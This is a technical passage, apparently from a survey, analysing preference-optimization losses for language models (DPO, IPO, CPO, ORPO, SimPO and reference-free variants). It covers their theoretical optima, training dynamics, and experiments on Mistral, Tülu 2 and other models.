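The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These are far too high for the probability of a whole response, since at most three responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.3 or more. Almost every long answer would fall below the threshold, which would make the variant the same as ordinary RLHF. But the trained models behaved very differently, so the experiments probably applied the threshold to individual tokens. If so, the proof about whole responses doesn't directly cover the experiments.

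### Results on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B

Xiao and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences between dialogue responses and then used PPO to train the language models. For each test prompt, they generated two responses with the trained model and compared its relative probabilities for the two with the reward model's preference. They measured the difference as the KL divergence between these two distributions, called the "matching divergence". A lower value means a closer match.

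| Model and method | Matching divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, $\beta=1$, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama, $\beta=1$, conditional ($\alpha=0.3$) | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT, $\beta=0.1$, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT, $\beta=0.1$, conditional ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| OPT, $\beta=1$, ordinary RLHF | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
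| OPT, $\beta=1$, conditional ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |

The headline results are improvements of 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The OPT figure comes from $\beta=0.1$, where dividing the rewards by $\beta$ raises the reward model's odds to the tenth power. Xiao and colleagues argue that the rescaled reward may be closer to the true one. At $\beta=1$, where the target is the reward model's own proportions, OPT improves by 24%.

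Even the improved models are far from matching the reward models' preferences. A policy that gave the two responses equal probability would score below 1.57 on every pair where the reward model's preference is weaker than 98.9%. Since the reward models' preferences were fairly evenly spread, such a policy would probably have beaten the conditional variant on Llama.

The conditional variant also made responses more than twice as long and lowered the measured entropy, despite its entropy term. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models concentrated on responses above the threshold. A threshold on tokens would also explain the greater length, because predictable tokens would no longer reduce a response's weight in the reference.

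### What the labels encode

Preference matching assumes that annotators' choices directly reveal how often the model should give each response. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) states this as an explicit assumption about an ideal model $\pi^*$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)^\beta}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)^\beta+\pi^*(y_2\mid x)^\beta}.$$

Fitting a policy to these preferences by maximum likelihood gives the bare loss. The paper proves that the learned policy's divergence from $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The proof assumes that the model class contains $\pi^*$, that the implicit rewards are bounded, and that the compared responses cover those on which candidate models disagree. If the model could put probability on any string, the comparisons would have to include nonsense strings to meet the last condition. In practice, the paper adds a KL penalty toward the starting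 model to the loss, so this method also depends on the starting model.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, consider a different assumption, that the labels encode the change needed to turn the starting model into the target. They describe this change by the distribution

$$q(y)\propto\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the fruit example, the starting model outputs apples 90% of the time and the target is 70%. The ratios of target to starting probability are 0.78 for apples and 3 for oranges, so $q$ assigns 20.6% to apples and 79.4% to oranges. Under this assumption, annotators would usually choose oranges, because the starting model doesn't output them often enough.

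Won and colleagues prove that if the labels follow $q^\beta$, the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the only implicit reward, up to a constant, for which fitting the preferences recovers $\pi^*$. The table shows the policy each loss would produce at $\beta=1$ when the target is 70% apples.

| Annotators choosing apples | DPO | Bare loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (labels encode the target) | 95.5% | 70% |
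| 20.6% (labels encode the change) | 70% | 20.6% |

Each loss recovers the target under only one of the two assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show that DPO's reward is better in general. Won and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta\log\pi$ would be right if the labels encoded the target directly.

They also describe how to construct data that satisfies their assumption. The winners come from the starting model, and the losers come from a distribution that errs in the opposite direction from the target. In the fruit example, the losers would have to be apples 97.2% of the time. Computing this distribution requires knowing the target, so nobody can use it directly to build a real dataset.

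They argue that the assumption is realistic by claiming it is equivalent to an ordering in which the target separates winners from losers much more widely than the starting model does, and the starting model separates them much more widely than the source of the losers does. They say that CPO and SimPO implicitly rely on this ordering. The proof doesn't establish the equivalence, because it uses only the fact that both separations make the winner's probability close to 1. Separations of 20 and 100 nats both do this, but the assumption requires a fixed ratio between the two.

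### Testing the two assumptions

In a synthetic test with 32 possible responses, Won and colleagues built the data to satisfy their assumption. DPO came closer to the target than SimPO and three other losses, as the theorem predicts. They then trained Mistral-7B on two real datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, once with DPO and once with the bare loss. On 1,000 test prompts, DPO's answers received higher average scores from a separate reward model. Won and colleagues conclude that these datasets are better understood as encoding the change rather than the target.

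The scores could have another explanation. Won and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.2 for both losses, while Liu and colleagues found that 100 worked best for the bare loss. The bare-loss policies had also become much more random. Their estimated entropy was 464 to 696 nats on UltraFeedback, compared with 375 for the starting model, and 694 to 882 nats on Magpie-Pro, compared with 418. Longer responses could account for part of the increase, but a loss with a uniform reference would be expected to raise entropy. A drop in fluency would lower the reward scores regardless of what the labels encode. A high average reward also isn't evidence of matching, since a policy that always gave the most popular answer would score higher than one that preserved the proportions of people's preferences.

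Preference data alone can't show whether a uniform reference is right. For any starting model, the same Bradley–Terry preferences could encode one target directly or encode the change from the starting model to a different target. We can tell which assumption holds only if we know the target independently.

For questions with a few short answers, a survey could supply the target distribution. Researchers could ask one group of people how often a model should recommend apples and oranges, and have another group choose between the two answers. If the first group wants 70% apples and 70% of the second group chooses apples, the labels encode the target. If 79% of the second group's choices are oranges, the labels encode the change to that target from a model that recommends apples 90% of the time. The second outcome seems unlikely unless the annotators know how often the starting model gives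 each answer. Labels in a public dataset also stay the same whichever model developers train on them, so they can't encode the change from every such model to a single target.

For longer text, one could check whether labels encode the target or the change by using pairs that differ in likelihood but not in quality, such as the answers with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" in the previous section. Suppose the starting model favors "heart attack" by 5 nats, and the target should use the two terms as often as that model does. At $\beta=1$, labels that encode the target would favor "heart attack" 99.3% of the time. Labels that encode the change would split evenly, as will those from annotators who judge only quality.

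## What the optimum is when one response almost always wins

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a winner $y_w$, a loser $y_l$ and an unseen response $y_u$ that annotators never compare with anything. If the winner wins each comparison with probability $p$, the DPO optimum given earlier, written as a ratio of probabilities, is

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

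With a uniform reference, the first factor is 1. The table shows the ratio for $\beta=0.1$.

| $p$ | Uniform reference | Reference favors the loser 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 59,049 | 59 |
| 0.9 | $3.5\times10^{9}$ | $3.5\times10^{6}$ |
| 0.99 | $9.0\times10^{19}$ | $9.0\times10^{16}$ |

The reference divides every ratio by 1,000, which determines the more likely response when annotators are evenly split. At $p=0.99$, however, nobody would ever sample the loser under either reference. This is partly because $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=1$ and $p=0.99$, dividing the ratio by 1,000 would still leave the loser about 10 times as likely as the winner.

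### Why the KL penalty fades

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this behavior to the way DPO and RLHF turn win probabilities into rewards. They write a general objective in which a function $\Psi$ sets the value of a win probability:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

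Here $\mu$ is the distribution from which the competing responses are sampled. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This function values a rise from 50% to 73% about as much as a rise from 99% to 99.6%. It has no upper limit, so the reward difference grows to infinity as $p$ approaches 1.

Always giving the winner incurs a finite KL penalty of $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, which is 10 for a winner with a log-likelihood of −100 and $\beta=0.1$. An infinite reward difference outweighs any finite penalty, so the loser's probability goes to zero for every positive $\beta$ and every reference that gives the winner nonzero probability. In this limit, it makes no difference whether the reference is the starting model or a uniform distribution.

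RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because its reward model underfits. Developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite even for a response that wins every recorded comparison, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

### No minimizer when the winner always wins

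At $p=1$, the bare reference-free loss for the pair is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss approaches 0 as the ratio of the losing response's probability to the winning response's shrinks, but it stays positive as long as the losing response has any probability. A language model gives every response a positive probability, so for every policy there is another with a lower loss, and no minimizer exists.

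The loss also doesn't determine which policy training should approach. These two policies have almost the same loss at $\beta=0.1$:

| Winner | Loser | Unseen | Bare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $10^{-10}$ | about 0.01 | 0.0954 |
| 0.01 | $10^{-12}$ | about 0.99 | 0.0953 |

The second policy almost never produces the winner, yet its loss is slightly lower because its ratio is slightly larger. The comparisons leave the policy free to vary within their null space, and here the ratio also has no finite target.

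With a log-likelihood score, the gap between winner and loser can keep growing only if the loser's probability keeps falling. A probability can't exceed 1, so the winner's score $\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ can't exceed 0. If all three responses start with probability 1/3, the winner's log-probability can rise by at most 1.1 nats. The loser's must fall by at least 20.9 nats to reach the 22-nat gap that is optimal at $p=0.9$. DPO's implicit reward for the winner also has an upper bound, $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, so adding a reference changes the bound but doesn't remove it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also observes that DPO's loss is lowest when the loser's probability is near zero, whatever the winner's probability. If both probabilities fall, the lost probability must go to other responses.

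Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove this for a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. The DPO loss then reaches its lower limit only when every winner is infinitely more likely than its loser, relative to the reference. Any policy that gives the losers zero probability and the winners positive probability qualifies, including one that gives nearly all its probability to responses outside the dataset. $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this limit but not the limit itself. The only condition on the reference is that it gives each response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the proof also covers the bare loss.

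If A beats B and B beats C, only A and the unseen responses can keep any probability in the limit. But if C also beats A, the wins form a cycle and the loss has a finite optimum. With a uniform reference and equally frequent comparisons, A, B and C are equally likely at that optimum.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a three-response example to argue that DPO permits worse policies than RLHF does. Their reference policy gives the two compared responses probability 0.5 each and the unseen response 0. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce it because the KL penalty would be infinite. This difference depends on the unseen response having zero reference probability. With a uniform reference, the reward $\beta\log\pi$ fits the comparison perfectly, and maximizing it with an entropy bonus produces the same policy,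 (0.1, 0, 0.9). RLHF can then avoid this policy only if its reward model scores unseen responses sensibly.

In an experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO's explicit KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

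### Why real data look deterministic

Few human preferences are unanimous, but many datasets record only one judgement per pair, so their observed win rates are always 0% or 100%. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. With a single label, the preferred response appears to win every time in 80% of such pairs, and the other response does in the remaining 20%. With three independent labels per pair, the labels would still be unanimous 52% of the time. Azar and colleagues also use an 80% preference to make the point that a preference can easily look certain when there are only a few labels, and the empirical optimum then gives the losing response zero probability.

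When a dataset records a winner for a near-tie, the loss pushes the two responses apart without limit, just as it does for a clear win. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined.

Nath and colleagues extend the theorem of Fisch and colleagues to datasets that contain such near-ties, and they allow for a uniform reference in part of the proof. When the true preference is 50–50, DPO's two implicit rewards become equal. This is the correct fit under the Bradley–Terry model, although Nath and colleagues describe it as underfitting. The problem comes from the single label, which doesn't show that the responses are tied.

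In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best score difference is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite at $p=1$. The paper's analysis of how well score differences can approximate these log-odds assumes that the log-odds are finite. This assumption is reasonable for the preferences of a large population, but it doesn't hold for the empirical frequencies in a dataset with one label per pair.

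### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets $\Psi(q)=q$. A win probability can't exceed 1, so the reward stays finite even if one response always wins. Their loss for a recorded pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ stands for the parameter they call $\tau$. The target $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ comes from average win rates. If there are only two responses and the opponent is equally likely to be either one, the winner has an average win rate of 3/4, counting a match against itself as half a win, and the loser has 1/4. The difference is 1/2, and the closed-form optimum divides it by $\beta$.

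With a uniform reference, the optimal ratio when one response always wins is $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is 148 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.65 at $\beta=1$. Unlike in DPO, this optimum still depends on $\beta$. If the response wins with probability $p$, the optimal log ratio is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ nats. At $\beta=0.1$, that is 2.5 nats for $p=0.75$ and 4.9 for $p=0.99$, compared with 11 and 46 under the bare loss.

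Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on three responses with a strict ranking, A above B above C, and one comparison of each pair. They gave each policy one parameter per response and trained it for 18,000 steps. DPO's policy converged to A whatever the value of $\beta$. For these data with a uniform reference, IPO's exact optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at $\beta=1$ and (0.964, 0.034, 0.001) at $\beta=0.1$.

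They also report an experiment in which DPO drives the probability of C, a response with no recorded wins, to zero. But the dataset they print contains only two comparisons, one where A beats B and one where B beats A. Neither loss has a gradient for C's parameter on those data, so C would keep its initial probability. The reported result would follow if C had lost at least one comparison.

In a last example with four responses, DPO favors one that beats a single opponent 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO favors one that beats every opponent 75% of the time. If every pair appears equally often and the reference is uniform, the exact minimum of the DPO loss ranks responses by their total win rates, so it also puts the consistent winner first. DPO's reported choice presumably reflects a limited sample or unfinished training.

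IPO's target also has costs:

- It no longer reproduces the annotators' proportions. At $\beta=1$, a 70% preference gives the bare loss an optimum of 70% and IPO an optimum of 55%.
- With one label per pair, every pair has the same target, whether the preference behind it was overwhelming or close to a tie.
- If the reference is the starting model, the target is relative to it, as Chen and colleagues point out. For the earlier pair in which the starting model favored the loser by 20 nats, $\beta=0.1$ gives a target of $-20+5=-15$ nats, so the loser stays ahead. A uniform reference would put the winner ahead by 5.

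Fisch and colleagues also found that more evidence that one response is better than another can bring their IPO scores closer together. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C, and IPO's target is a gap of 5 nats per pair. IPO then puts A 10 nats above C. If annotators also compare A with C directly and prefer A, the target for that pair is also 5 nats, and the best compromise among the three targets puts A only 6.7 nats above C.

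The loss still does not constrain the probability of the unseen response. In both (0.993, 0.007, 0) and (0.0148, 0.0001, 0.985), the ratio of the first two probabilities is 148, so both have an IPO loss of essentially zero. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues work through the same case with a uniform reference over three responses, only two of which appear in comparisons, and find infinitely many minimizers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise objects that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference.

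IPO does have a unique optimum if every response can appear in comparisons. For text, this condition would again require annotators to judge random strings. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference.

### What other remedies do to the optimum

CPO adds a supervised term, $-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to the bare loss. For the two policies in the earlier table, the total is 0.11 when the winner has probability 0.99 and 4.70 when it has 0.01. The total approaches zero only as the winner's probability approaches 1, which leaves none for the unseen response, even if it is also a good answer.

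The supervised term trains on whichever response is recorded as the winner, so when both responses sometimes win, it trains on both. For moderate preferences, this prevents extreme ratios. At $\beta=0.1$ and $p=0.75$, the bare loss makes the more popular response 59,049 times as likely as the other, but CPO gives the two responses probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The supervised term doesn't prevent extreme ratios when preferences are nearly deterministic. At the same $\beta$ and $p=0.99$, CPO's optimal ratio is 1.2 billion.

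**ORPO's log-odds.** Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024, also combines a supervised term with a reference-free preference term. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that $\log\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$. ORPO's score is

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)},$$

and its preference term is $-\log\sigma(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l))$. Unlike a log-likelihood, this score has no upper bound. When $\bar p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the average log-probability gains only 0.10 nats, while the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 6.9. ORPO can therefore keep separating two responses by raising the winner as well as by lowering the loser. If the winner always wins, the preference term still has no minimizer, and the two terms together approach zero only when all the probability is on the winner.

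**Label smoothing** treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Nath and colleagues describe it as a usual response to flipped labels. A response that wins every recorded comparison then counts as winning with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the optimal ratio is the finite value $((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{1/\beta}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is again 3.5 billion. Lowering the ratio to IPO's 148 would require treating 38% of the labels as wrong. Label smoothing still does not constrain the probability of the unseen response.

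With $p=0.99$, $\beta=2$ and a target margin of $\gamma=1$, SimPO's optimal gap between the winner's and loser's average log-probabilities is 2.8 nats per token, or 280 nats over 100 tokens. Without the margin, it would be 2.3 nats per token. Because an average log-probability can't exceed 0, a gap of 2.8 requires the loser's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of 6% or less. At $p=1$, SimPO has no minimizer for any $\gamma$.

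Fisch and colleagues replace the preference labels with scores from a separate reward model and train the policy so that the difference between two responses' implicit rewards matches the difference between their scores. If the score difference is finite, so is the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. With a uniform reference, a score difference of 2 and $\beta=0.1$ give a ratio of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. In their summarization experiments, which kept an ordinary reference model, this method beat both DPO and IPO when the training labels favored shorter summaries more than the true reward did.

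Another proposal is to add $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to the DPO loss. This divergence is an average over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference can produce. In the three-response example, setting the derivatives to zero shows that the unseen response keeps exactly its reference probability. With a uniform reference, $\beta=0.1$ and a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.666 for the winning response, 0.0006 for the losing one and 0.333 for the unseen one. In a real language model, the penalty with a uniform reference would preserve the probability of every meaningless string. In the summarization experiments, adding the penalty to DPO brought no benefit relative to the methods that used reward scores.

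*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines several of these ideas without a reference model. Its loss has a supervised term for the winner, a penalty that grows as the probabilities of the loser's tokens fall, and a preference term that becomes exactly zero once the winner leads by 1.5 nats. With the paper's settings, the optimum is (0.82, 0.18, 0) if the three responses are single tokens and the winner always wins. Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO and SimPO on two chat benchmarks, using models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

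The table compares the optima when one response always wins. It uses a uniform reference for objectives that need one, and $\beta=0.1$ except for SimPO and SLIME.

| Loss | Winner-to-loser ratio | Unseen response |
|---|---|---|
| Bare loss | no finite optimum | free |
| CPO, ORPO | no finite optimum | goes to 0 |
| SimPO | no finite optimum | free |
| IPO | 148 | free |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 3.5 billion | free |
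| DPO plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$, weight 0.1 | about 1,050 | keeps its reference probability |
| SLIME, one-token responses | 4.5 | 0 |

### Where gradient descent leads

Training can produce a definite policy even when the loss has no minimizer, because the training procedure determines which of the loss-reducing directions the policy follows. Suppose each of the three responses has its own logit, and the policy converts the logits into probabilities. Gradient descent on the bare loss raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the unseen response's unchanged. The winner's probability therefore rises at every step and approaches 1. The policy (0.01, $10^{-12}$, 0.99) also has a low loss, but gradient descent won't reach it from a uniform start.

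The approach also slows down sharply. Let $m$ be the winner's lead in nats and $t$ the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps and a start with the two responses equally likely,

$$\beta m+e^{\beta m}=1+2\beta^2t.$$

The lead thus grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. At $\beta=0.1$:

| Training time $t$ | Winner's lead | Value of $p$ with this optimum |
|---|---|---|
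| 510 | 22 nats | 0.9 |
| 5,130 | 46 nats | 0.99 |
| 50,200 | 69 nats | 0.999 |

Stopping early therefore has the same effect on this pair as assuming the winner wins less often. Training until $t=510$ gives the same lead as training to convergence with 10% label smoothing.

Early stopping also keeps the reference relevant. If the loser starts 20 nats ahead, then at $t=510$ the winner leads by 2 nats under DPO and by 19 under the bare loss. By $t=50{,}200$, the leads are 49 and 69. The difference between them approaches 20 nats, but it matters less as both leads grow.

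In real networks, responses share parameters, so training can also lower the winner's probability. Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which has one parameter per token and ignores word order. Suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "sure" and "no", and "yes sure" beats "yes no". Both responses contain "yes", so the gradient only raises the parameter for "sure" and lowers the one for "no". The first column below shows how much training has raised the parameter for "sure".

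| Change | "yes sure" (winner) | "yes no" (loser) | "sure sure" (unseen) | Bare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 | 0.437 |
| 5 | 0.007 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.987 | 0.313 |

The loss falls throughout, but the winner's probability rises only at first. Eventually the model produces almost nothing but "sure sure", which contains the distinguishing token twice. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability moves toward strings of this kind in general. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives the condition for a single training step. The effect of a pair on its own winner's log-likelihood has the same sign as

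$$\big\langle\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x),\;\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

If the two gradients overlap enough, this product is negative and the winner becomes less likely. As before, the reference changes only the size of a pair's contribution.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that when a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, which has the largest possible smallest margin for a given parameter norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) adds that this direction doesn't depend on the initialization or the step size, as long as the steps are bounded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly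 an increase in the norm while the direction changes slowly.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) applies this result to DPO by approximating the network as linear around its starting weights. Each pair then has a feature vector, $\beta(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$, and the weight change converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution for these vectors. The bare loss has the same feature vectors and differs only by a fixed offset for each pair, the starting model's scaled log-ratio, which becomes negligible as the weight change grows. Under this approximation, DPO and the bare loss therefore also share a limiting direction.

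The result has two limitations for language models. First, a network that trains for long enough leaves the region where the linear approximation holds. Second, the 2017 proof covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with Adam or a variant, and Adam changes the preferred direction, according to the same paper.

### Why trained models stop short

Training usually ends long before reaching these limits. In the maximum-margin solution, only the hardest pairs determine the direction, so Sasaki and Sato measured how unevenly pairs contributed to the weight change. With GPT-2 and 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs contributed about 11% of the total gradient weight at the start and 40% to 44% after 1,000 passes through the data. The contributions became concentrated faster in larger models, within three passes for those with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

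Preference training typically makes only a few passes over the data with a small learning rate, so the trained model still resembles its starting point. Afanasyev and Iov used one pass and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ that decayed to zero, and CPO's main experiment took about 170 training steps.

Shared parameters can also keep the ratios finite. Suppose 100 similar prompts each have one label, and the shorter answer wins 80 times. A model that memorized every prompt could keep increasing the ratios for all 100 pairs without limit, but one that treats the prompts alike has to fit an 80% preference for the shorter answer, which has a finite optimum. Fisch and colleagues expect degeneration in typical datasets because language models have far more parameters than there are pairs, which makes memorization possible in principle. But in a few passes over the data, a model may learn mainly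 what the pairs have in common.

Theoretical work sometimes guarantees a minimizer by bounding the parameters directly. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes that log-probabilities are, up to normalization, linear in feature vectors of length at most 1, and that the parameter vector has length at most $B$. The log-probabilities of two responses to the same prompt then differ by at most $2B$ nats, even if one response always wins.

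A model can order the pairs correctly without reaching the infinite optimum. Wills and colleagues bound the drop in accuracy by $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the logistic loss exceeds its lower limit. An excess of 0.005 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. With a uniform reference, this is the ranking accuracy defined earlier. The bound doesn't cover unseen responses. The policy (0.01, $10^{-12}$, 0.99) orders its one pair correctly even though it puts 0.99 of its probability on an unseen response.

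No single stopping time suits every pair. In the bag-of-words analysis, the preferred response's probability falls fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one, while pairs whose responses are very different may still need more training. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping has to balance degeneration on similar pairs against underfitting on the others.

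## Experiments that train with and without the reference

When Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B for translation, DPO and the bare reference-free loss gave almost equal scores, but training lasted only about 170 updates. In July 2024, Liu and colleagues compared the two losses over about 6,000 updates, making three passes through 64,000 preference pairs in batches of 32.

### Changing only the reward

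They started from a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on chat data and trained it on UltraFeedback. Each prompt comes with four responses from different models, scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring response is the winner, and the loser is chosen at random from the other three. They kept the data and training recipe fixed and changed only the implicit reward. DPO used the starting model as its reference, the bare loss used none, and the third loss used the $\beta\log p(x\mid y)$ reward, which amounts to a reference that models language without conditioning on the prompt.

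The score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and the ranking accuracy is for held-out pairs.

| Training | Score | Ranking accuracy | Output length | Best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Bare loss | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| $\beta\log p(x\mid y)$ as reward | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

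The bare loss improved the starting model by five points, so training without a reference can work. It also ranked the held-out pairs best, as expected from a loss that trains likelihood directly. But it won fewer comparisons than DPO, and its responses were twice as long.

In the last row, a reference that ignores the prompt brought the output back to nearly the length DPO produced. To control length, the reference apparently only needs to offset the lower probability of longer text, and doesn't need to reflect how the starting model answers a particular prompt. The score recovered much less, from 12.84 to 13.63.

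Liu and colleagues give no error bars, and the table shows each loss at the $\beta$ that scored best on the benchmark itself. The 3.4-point gap between DPO and the bare loss is probably real, but the 0.8-point gap between the two alternatives could easily be noise.

### The end-of-sequence token

To find out where the extra length came from, they looked at the end-of-sequence token, which a model generates to end its response. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO lowered the probability of this one the most, which makes responses longer. The drop was larger when $\beta$ was smaller.

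Compared with DPO, the bare loss gave this token more extreme probabilities, but the token's log-probability differed less between winning and losing responses. The model had become less likely to stop in general, without learning much about when it should stop.

In one example, a user asks for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The model trained with the bare loss adds a list of toppings, six suggested combinations of them, and a long sign-off. The DPO model's answer ends soon after the cooking instructions.

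The loss is a plausible reason for this. Winners tend to be longer than losers, and without a reference to offset the effect of length on log-probability, training has to close the whole gap by changing the policy. One way to do that is to make long text more probable. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for example by training on pairs of equal length.

### Weakening the reference instead of removing it

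A smaller $\beta$ lets DPO move further from its reference, so a sweep over $\beta$ shows what happens as the constraint weakens toward zero. Liu and colleagues ran this sweep on the same Mistral model and on Tülu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2.

| $\beta$ in DPO | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tülu 2 score | Tülu 2 ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
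| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Ranking accuracy rises all the way down the table, while the score peaks and then drops. On Tülu 2, the last step produced a model that no longer wrote usable text. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

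The last Mistral row is close to the bare loss, which scored 12.84 with a ranking accuracy of 69.7%. On these two measures, removing the reference had about the same effect as making it too weak.

The sweep also affects how to interpret claims that reference-free losses beat DPO. In what Liu and colleagues call a comparable setting, ORPO scored 14.7, which is higher than Zephyr, an earlier model trained with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ (13.42), but not higher than DPO at $\beta=0.01$. Changing $\beta$ shifted DPO's score by almost four points, slightly more than the difference between DPO and the bare loss.

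Removing the reference from only some pairs gave a different result. Yuan and colleagues found that Hybrid-DPO, which drops the reference only on pairs where it gives the loser a higher probability, beat DPO in direct comparisons. They trained with $\beta=0.01$ for one pass through the data. At this $\beta$, a pair that the reference misorders by 20 nats starts with a gradient weight of 0.55 under Hybrid-DPO and 0.50 under DPO, so the rule changes the early updates only slightly. Keeping the reference on the remaining pairs may explain the different result, but the experiment used another model (Llama-3-8B) and had no run with the reference removed everywhere.

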